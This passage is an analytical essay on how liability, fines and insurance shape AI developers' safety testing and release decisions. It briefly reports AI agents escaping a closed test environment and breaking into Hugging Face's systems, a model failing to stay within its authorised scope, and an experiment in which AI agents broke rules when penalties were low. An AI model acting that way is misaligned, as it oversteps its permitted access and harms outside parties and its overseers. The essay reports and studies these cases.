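The developer could study attacks around the world to learn which ones involved its model, then warn network owners what to look for. Suppose this halves the damage to $50 million but lets victims trace 40% of the remaining damage to the model. The developer would pay $20 million. A purely calculating developer would not do the study, because it would cost the developer an extra $15 million plus the price of the research, even though it would spare other people $50 million of damage.

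Negligence liability gives developers another reason not to investigate, because a study could also show that they were careless. Ramakrishnan proposes that if a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, the case could go to a jury without further evidence that the developer took too little care. A developer would then gain less by having no embarrassing documents, but it might still gain something, since the jury could be harsher after seeing a memo that predicted the harm.

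The argument is about incentives, and Ramakrishnan does not test it on AI companies. The cybersecurity interviews support it well for investigations after an accident, but less well for tests beforehand. It also matters who inside the company sees the danger as a legal one, because a researcher who wants to publish her findings may do so until a lawyer objects.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue nearly the opposite, that good records reduce liability for responsible developers. A company that has documented its tests can show a court that it took reasonable care. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation can significantly reduce an operator's liability.

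This is true of a company whose records look good, and the breach lawyers already act on it. They were more willing to commission a report when the victim had strong security or needed to satisfy a regulator. But a developer doesn't know what a test will show before running it. A company that expects reassuring results therefore has more reason to test and keep records than one that fears bad results, although testing would be more useful at the second company.

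Courts could weaken this incentive by treating missing records as suspicious. One breach lawyer asked for written recommendations because a judge who found none might conclude that the company had put litigation ahead of acting responsibly. If most judges thought this way, not putting recommendations in writing would also be risky.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil is more optimistic about liability than Ramakrishnan. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he says it should be the centrepiece of AI governance because developers and their customers receive most of the benefits of more capable AI while other people bear most of the risk. He wants strict liability, and he also wants courts to use punitive damages to deal with disasters too large for a company to pay for.

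His idea is to charge for such a disaster in advance, when a smaller accident of a related kind occurs. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the company could pay only $100 billion. The expected damage that it would never pay for is

0.0001 × $900 billion = $90 million.

If there is also a 10% chance that a small accident reveals the same danger and leads to a judgment, punitive damages of $900 million in that case would make up the difference by adding $90 million to the company's expected liability. (The figures are invented.) A calculating company would then take the whole risk into account before release.

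This could make the company more cautious without relying on anyone's conscience. But the court would have to estimate the chance of the larger disaster, and some of the best evidence would come from the company's own tests. The estimate would be harder to prove if the company had run few tests or written little about them. Weil's proposal therefore depends on records that liability may discourage companies from creating. A company would also have a strong reason to treat a small accident as an isolated fault and not ask what else the model might have done.

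The constitutional limit on punitive damages is another obstacle. If the small accident caused $20 million of damage, a $900 million award would be 45 times the compensation, far above the ratio the Supreme Court usually allows.

Weil accepts that his approach does not work for disasters that come without a smaller accident first. He also accepts that it does little for safety research, because a company that discovers a better way to test models pays for the work while its competitors share the benefit. He suggests prizes and public subsidies to encourage that research. His argument for liability is therefore compatible with Ramakrishnan's view that lawsuits alone will not produce enough research on risk.

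### What insurers do with liability

The history of cyber insurance casts doubt on whether insurance would correct some of these incentives, even though an insurer that pays for accidents should want its clients to learn from them. In 2002, California passed the first American law requiring companies to report data breaches, and victims who learned of a breach could then sue. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which legal costs averaged $1.07 million per breached company, compared with $990,000 for finding and investigating the breach. Insurers started selling cover for such legal costs, and lawyers became a natural way to control them.

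Insurers had also hoped to learn which precautions work. But Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the lawyers insurers supply to oversee an investigation sometimes do not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, so insurers pay for advice that deprives them of that data. Schwarcz and Wolff expect something similar with AI, where insurers could help developers reduce their liability without reducing the danger.

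Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that insurers can do better. He works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says he finished the research before joining it. Cyber insurers now scan their clients' systems continuously instead of relying on annual questionnaires, and have agreed to demand certain precautions, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also gives insurers some credit for making multi-factor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity in more than one way, standard.

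These examples show that insurers can spread a simple precaution once they know it works. Discovering a new danger is harder and depends on access to the company's systems. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers cannot see which models their clients run, how clients govern those models, or whether the safeguards clients claim to have exist.

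Trout gives a stronger example from nuclear power. Insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. Insurers with a lot to lose can evidently take an unlikely disaster seriously, but nuclear insurers also inspect the plants.

Trout largely agrees with his opponents about lawyers. He writes that an insurer may see spending on lawyers as a less risky investment than spending on safety, and that only a change in policy can fix this. He favours disclosure rules along with no-fault liability for certain catastrophes, which would leave less to argue about in court. His precedent is workers' compensation, which in the 1910s made American employers responsible for injuries at work. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

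Other changes in technology and working practices could explain part of that fall. The comparison is also limited because harm from AI can be harder to trace than a workplace injury. An employer can hardly avoid knowing that a worker has lost a hand in its machine, and the worker can easily show where it happened, but a hospital whose network has failed may never find out whether an attacker used AI. No-fault liability gives a company less reason to avoid learning about harm when victims can trace the harm without its help.

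### Making ignorance less attractive

Lawmakers could penalise a company for failing to investigate or disclose a danger. The penalty might have to be large. In the earlier example, a company skipped a safety study that would have saved it *S* = $5 million but added *p* × *D* = $10 million to its expected damages. Write *P* for a penalty for not doing the study, and *q* for the chance of having to pay it. A purely calculating company does the study if

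*S* + *q* × *P* > *p* × *D*.

With these numbers, the expected penalty has to exceed $5 million. If regulators catch half of the companies that fail to investigate, the fine has to be more than $10 million. The $1 million maximum for a first violation in the American state laws would not be enough, even if regulators caught every one of these companies.

It is also hard to punish a company for failing to investigate a risk. A regulator can check whether the company has filed a report, but it can fault the company for not studying a new danger only if it knows that the danger was worth studying. A detailed list of compulsory tests would be easy to enforce but would encourage box-ticking. A broad duty to investigate serious risks would be closer to the standards that the privacy officers praised, but companies would find it harder to know when they had done enough.

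Schwarcz and colleagues prefer to protect the investigation and require the company to disclose the facts separately. They propose a new legal privilege for work done after a cyberattack, whether or not a lawyer directed it. Companies could then share a frank report with insurers and regulators without having to give it to plaintiffs. In return, the law would require companies to preserve and disclose evidence about the attack, perhaps through software that collects it automatically.

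The open-weights example shows why this might work. The developer avoided the study because it would raise the share of damage that victims could trace from 5% to 40%. If an independent record let victims trace 40% anyway, the developer would pay $40 million without the study and $20 million with it, so the study would save it money. Such a record would be difficult to create for models that run on other people's computers, but much easier for a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

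Schwarcz and colleagues would not extend the privilege to work done before an attack, because they found little evidence that fear of disclosure greatly distorts that work, and because plaintiffs need it to prove carelessness. The same reasoning would let plaintiffs obtain an AI developer's pre-release tests. If developers fear disclosure of those tests more than other companies fear disclosure of network assessments, lawmakers would face a harder choice between encouraging frank tests and holding careless developers responsible.

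Independent evaluators can avoid some of this, because they can look for dangers that the company would prefer not to find. Credit card companies already require something similar after a theft of card data. A certified investigator has to examine the breach and share the results with the industry's standards council, even if the victim's lawyers object. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target accepted that plaintiffs could see this investigation, but it commissioned a second one under its lawyers' supervision and kept that one confidential. An outside evaluation therefore guarantees some findings, but the company may still do its frankest analysis in a separate, confidential investigation.

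It also matters who chooses the evaluators. The forensic investigators in the interviews were technically skilled outsiders, but they still left things out to please the law firms that hired them. An evaluator who needs an AI developer's permission to keep working could face the same pressure. Ramakrishnan wants a stronger arrangement than a consultant's contract, in which government institutions or "credibly neutral" experts have the power to make sure developers investigate properly.

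Ramakrishnan, Schwarcz and Wolff all want rules that apply before harm occurs. If a developer has to show adequate test results before releasing a model, not knowing the model's risks prevents the release instead of helping the company defend itself in court. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to experiment early with compulsory tests, audits and reports of harm, although they expect regulators to make some mistakes. The United States waited until 2022 to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, after two decades of mostly hoping that insurers would collect the data.

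Regulation can also lead companies to leave out uncomfortable information, however. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power in Japan before the Fukushima disaster, which found that the system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal rules were still followed. General Motors removed the word "stall" from a document going to both a regulator and dealers. A regulator that relies on a developer's written summary could have the same problem, since a lawyer can edit the summary. Evaluators who can run the tests themselves would depend less on the company's wording.

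## What is known of AI developers and their staff

No one appears to have published a survey, interview study or experiment on how AI company staff respond to fines or liability. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from the reasons companies give for their release decisions, what employees have asked governments to do, and what laws the companies want.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest available evidence, from a survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Two-thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects on the real world. But the question did not specify the kind of responsibility, so respondents could agree whether they thought engineers should feel bad about the harm they cause or wanted courts to make companies pay for it. More than three-quarters of the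 respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the analysis included only about 4% of the people invited.

The survey also asked respondents what worried them most about AI. Nearly a quarter of the answers concerned how people use it, including malicious use, misuse and overuse. Only about 3% mentioned irresponsibility by developers or users, and a similar share mentioned the profit motive. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for how it is used. If researchers at AI companies think this way, some may not regard a release as their own ethical decision, whether or not the company could be fined.

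Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested how penalties affect compliance by AI agents, using twelve models. They found that stating a penalty can turn a legal duty into a cost-benefit calculation that favours breaking the rule. Some models treated the rule as binding however the researchers worded it, while others broke it when the penalty was low. The results closely resemble those of the 1999 pollution experiments, but they don't show how employees behave. They would matter if developers left compliance work to such agents.

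### Reasons for releasing and for waiting

So far, developers have made release decisions when penalties were small or unlikely, so their arguments about those decisions give a rough idea of how much ethical reasoning penalties could crowd out. Three cases are fairly well documented.

The first is a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on which safeguards more capable models need. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

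The ethical argument for this condition is that the public may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place. There is also a commercial argument, because a company that stops will lose customers and investors. If Anthropic's closest rival were at least as careful as Anthropic, the ethical reason to keep up would mostly disappear, but the commercial one would remain.

The policy analysts Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and the firms that supply computing power will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns, so even a company founded on safety has to behave much like any other. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, accepts that the pressure was real but doesn't think it led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

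California's fines for developers that break their own safety frameworks probably had little to do with Anthropic's decision to loosen its Responsible Scaling Policy. The timing is what one would expect if Anthropic were trying to limit its legal exposure, since the fines took effect under SB 53 on 1 January 2026 and the company loosened the policy less than eight weeks later. But Anthropic had already published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

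The second case is the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued the company in August 2025, in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Their complaint alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the launch up to beat a Google event by a day, which squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. It also alleges that he overruled staff who asked for more time. The Washington Post had reported in July 2024 that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In court, it denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and blamed misuse of the product.

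These are allegations, and the plaintiffs' lawyers have a strong incentive to emphasise a commercial motive. OpenAI's answer is also a legal document, written more than a year after the decision, so it is weak evidence of how anyone reasoned at the time.

The third case is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, also reports that OpenAI delayed its newest model over safety concerns.

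This model came after a serious accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the incident, according to Axios. OpenAI's lawyers therefore had good reason to fear a second accident, whatever its researchers thought about the people it might hurt.

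The table gives possible reasons for each decision. Only some of them appear in what the companies or their critics have said.

| Decision | Ethical reason | Commercial reason | Legal reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic makes a pause depend on its lead | Less careful rivals would otherwise set the pace | A pause would lose customers and investors | Probably a minor one |
| OpenAI tests GPT-4o for only a week (alleged) | People would benefit from the model sooner | To launch before Google | None, since the risk of lawsuits favoured waiting |
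| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model might harm outsiders | Another accident could drive customers away | Investigators were already looking into the last one |

GPT-4o is the most informative case because the legal and commercial reasons conflicted. Negligence law applied to OpenAI in May 2024 as it does now. If the allegations are true, the risk of being sued did not lead OpenAI to give its safety team a few more weeks. The Astra decision is better evidence of restraint, because shelving a finished model costs money, but all three kinds of reason favoured waiting, so it is poor evidence of motive.

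The reasons a company gives in public may also not be its real ones. When it explains a delay, it is addressing customers, employees, regulators and potential litigants, who all like to hear that safety came first. It can also defend a release on ethical grounds. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared this with seat belts and traffic laws, which made cars safer without stopping people from driving. They may well believe this, but the belief also suits a company that earns money from releases.

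### What staff have asked for

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down now. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

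In *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the day it came out. It had 1,134 entries, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter had signed anonymously, and 70 people left public comments.

More than 60 of those comments mention neither fines nor lawsuits. About a quarter mention competition or a race. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that the labs seem "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI wanted to change companies' "default incentives", which could include penalties, though the remedy she named was international coordination. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic asked for binding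 regulation. Teddy Lee, also of Anthropic, wrote only that seat belts and speed limits save lives. Since drivers are fined for speeding, his comment may come closest to asking for a penalty.

The comments read mostly like ethical reasoning. People wrote about what could happen to humanity, and hardly anyone mentioned what an accident would cost their employer. But they were writing in public, under their own names, in support of a statement their bosses had signed. People who think of safety as a legal cost had little reason to sign, and even less reason to express that view in a comment.

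The comments are more useful as evidence of what these employees think stands in their way. Several employees say they want to be careful but can't, because a rival would go ahead. Nolan reports the same view from outside experts, who say that no company can credibly slow down alone and that the labs want rules that bind all of them at once. For someone in that position, a penalty is valuable mainly because it also applies to the rival. Cooter described how a credible law can move a whole industry in this situation from one stable pattern to another. An engineer who already wants to wait could welcome such a law without starting to treat safety as a calculation, because it would give her a better chance of winning the argument for waiting.

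That effect requires a penalty large enough to deter the rival. A maximum fine of $1 million gives little assurance that the rival will wait.

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, which would have let the state seek far larger fines than today's law allows. They argued that the most powerful models could soon help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. So at least some staff have supported penalties on ethical grounds, although some of the signatories had already left the companies whose decisions they wanted to penalise. The governor vetoed the bill, so we don't know whether they would have kept reasoning that way after years under the law.

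### What the companies want from the law

In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of the enforcement in SB 1047 that would apply before any harm had occurred, and to hold developers liable if they caused a catastrophe. Courts would then consider how good the developer's safety plan had been. In August, after the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

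Anthropic's July proposal relied heavily on deterrence. A developer would have chosen its own precautions, knowing that it might have to defend them in court. This approach works best for a company that calculates well and can pay for the damage. The proposal would also have spared Anthropic a regulator second-guessing its tests. A company could support it for either reason.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about liability. WIRED reported in April that OpenAI supported Illinois SB 3444, a separate bill from the one that became the state's AI safety law. SB 3444 would exempt developers that publish safety reports from liability for "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

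The bill would have changed the calculation in the earlier example of a month of extra testing. The company would no longer have to pay for the largest harms if it had only been careless, so waiting would reduce its expected payments only if a court might call the early launch reckless. A purely calculating company would lose much of its legal reason to wait where the harm to other people is greatest.

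OpenAI also supported the Illinois law that fines developers up to $3 million. Its positions are consistent with a preference for small, predictable fines over large, unpredictable damages, but also with a sincere belief that transparency works better than lawsuits. The policy writer Dean Ball, who doubts that tort liability does much to prevent catastrophes, was OpenAI's head of strategic futures when he signed "Pacing the Frontier".

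Any company that wanted less liability would find the crowding-out argument attractive, because it makes removing a penalty sound like a way to protect employees' consciences. That is reason for suspicion when a developer uses the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The first enforcement cases

The threat of penalties became much more concrete on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied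 that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

The complaint's caption cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total will depend mostly on how a court counts violations. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

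Taking away profits sounds severe, but on its own it would not deter a purely calculating company. Suppose a risky practice earns *G*, and there is a chance *p* that a court takes that profit away and adds a penalty *F*. The company expects to make

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *F*.

If *F* is zero, this is positive for any *p* below 100%, so the company has a financial reason to take the risk. If, to invent figures, *G* is $40 million and *p* is 30%, the company would expect to keep $28 million. *F* would have to be about $93 million to cancel that out, or more than 37,000 violations at $2,500 each. A court order to change the practice could matter more than the money.

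The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. The demands cover records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency reportedly plans to question top executives at both companies. No outcome of the FTC inquiry has been reported, and the California case is also at an early stage, so neither has yet produced a penalty or settlement that could show how a developer behaves after paying one. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users.

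The California case and much of the FTC inquiry concern what models did during tests, before release. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. A developer could respond by isolating its tests better, as Ferguson clearly wants, or by running fewer dangerous tests. Liability already gives companies reasons not to look for risks, and liability for tests would add another.

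Officials have not presented these cases as matters of price. When Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in October, he said that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks by their models (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Expressive theories of law predict that such language strengthens moral reluctance. It may do so among engineers who already felt uneasy about the events of July. Employees who think the state is picking on their company might instead become more defensive, which would fit the experiments in which large sanctions strengthened moral judgement only among people who trusted the authorities.

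### Two predictions about lawyers and engineers

Legal scholars have made two predictions about how the form of liability affects different people in a company. Both support negligence over its alternatives, but for different reasons.

Ramakrishnan expects a negligence rule to give the general counsel, the company's top lawyer, an argument for safeguards, and expects strict liability to take that argument away.

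Choi (2024) argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that most approaches to AI law focus on the technology rather than the engineers, which lets engineers dissociate themselves from the harm they impose on others. The EU AI Act, for example, bases some duties on how much computing power went into a model, and product liability depends on whether the product was defective. Negligence depends on whether people were careful when they designed, tested and released the system. An engineer who expects to explain her own choices to a jury may find it harder to think of the harm as something the model did.

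Ramakrishnan's prediction depends on the lawyer knowing roughly what a court would accept as careful, and Choi gives reasons to doubt that she would. Software engineers have tried for decades to define reasonable development practices without agreeing, and the main US government framework for managing AI risk leaves the choice of thresholds to human judgement. Choi is somewhat more hopeful about AI, because the field is fairly small and most developers use similar methods. Until they agree on how to test a model, though, the general counsel can't tell executives clearly how much legal protection they would get in return for a definite delay.

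Ryan Calo, the law professor who doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers, told Axios that negligence law can still push them towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. The interviews with breach lawyers support him on testing before an attack, but they also describe lawyers who, after an attack, kept engineers off calls and advice out of writing. A more influential general counsel therefore isn't always good for safety.

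Sooy's experiment with managers gives some support to Choi's prediction. When people faced a personal penalty, an admission of fault made them more likely to see the choice as ethical, but the effect disappeared when the firm paid. As Choi explains, in an ordinary negligence case the employer usually pays for what its employees did, so engineers would face questions about their conduct but probably wouldn't pay damages. It is unclear whether questions alone would lead them to see the choice as ethical. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues also suggests that researchers were inclined to attribute the problem to users at a time when hardly any court had treated AI as a product, so product liability could strengthen that habit but can't have created it.

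Much depends on the standard of care. Under the usual standard, a company that follows industry practice can still be liable if the whole industry is careless. Choi thinks AI developers might be better suited to the standard for doctors and lawyers, who are liable only if they depart from what their profession customarily does. This would leave room for honest disagreement about methods. But if every AI company tested its models for a week, that would be the custom, and a researcher who wanted a month could no longer argue that the law might require it. Professional liability also gave doctors a reason to practise defensively.

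The two predicted effects could also interfere with each other. If the general counsel becomes the person who argues for safeguards, colleagues may come to see every safety concern as a legal one. An engineer worried about hospitals might then leave the matter to the lawyer, creating the kind of distance Choi wants to close.

### What penalties might do in each role

Nobody has studied these roles separately inside an AI company, so any account of how penalties affect them has to be inferred from the limited evidence about developers and from research on other industries.

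**Researchers** seem the least likely to start calculating fines. They don't pay them, they rarely handle legal risk, and those who comment in public talk about harm to other people. Penalties are more likely to lead lawyers to ask researchers to write less or keep their results within a small group. Researchers' ethical views could then stay the same but have less influence on the release. A researcher who blames misuse on users may have had few scruples about the release even without penalties.

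Safety staff probably have the most to gain and lose from penalties. When a safety framework clearly requires another month of tests, they can cite the threat of a fine and a damaging lawsuit without having to persuade anyone to care about safety. If the framework doesn't call for the tests, a colleague can reply that the law doesn't require them. Legal risk may also make safety staff less frank. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may censor themselves when outsiders check whether a company follows its own framework, because a review showing that the company knew of a danger and didn't respond adequately could help establish negligence. It adds that employees may hold back if everyone benefits from a deployment or a higher company valuation. It suggests anonymous reporting, private interviews and a clear explanation of what confidentiality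 agreements forbid. These measures would reduce fear of the employer more than fear of the courts, since a plaintiff could still use what an employee said.

Lawyers have always had to calculate the company's exposure, so a penalty has little ethical reasoning to displace and mainly gives them more say. Whether that makes releases safer depends on what protects the company best. Lawyers will ask for tests if a record of careful testing does, but they may ask for silence if the company is safer without a damaging document. California's dispute with OpenAI may show how advice to stay silent looks from outside. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and a court has yet to decide who is right.

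**Executives** already make calculative decisions, mostly about competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that many AI developers feel the risk of falling behind is much more pressing than a rare and uncertain liability, because they are spending money fast and may not survive if they fall behind. Kaplan's explanation of Anthropic's policy and the allegations about GPT-4o are both consistent with this. A small fine is unlikely to make such executives much more calculative. It could still do some damage at a company where conscience only just outweighs the gain from launching. Executives who sign statements asking to be slowed down presumably feel some of that conflict.

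Larger and more personal consequences would give an executive a reason to delay a launch, which a fine of a few minutes' revenue does not. In the vignette surveys, managers responded more consistently to penalties against themselves than to penalties against the firm. An executive who has to testify under oath about a launch will probably remember it at the next one, whether she thinks of the people who were hurt or only of the questions she was asked.
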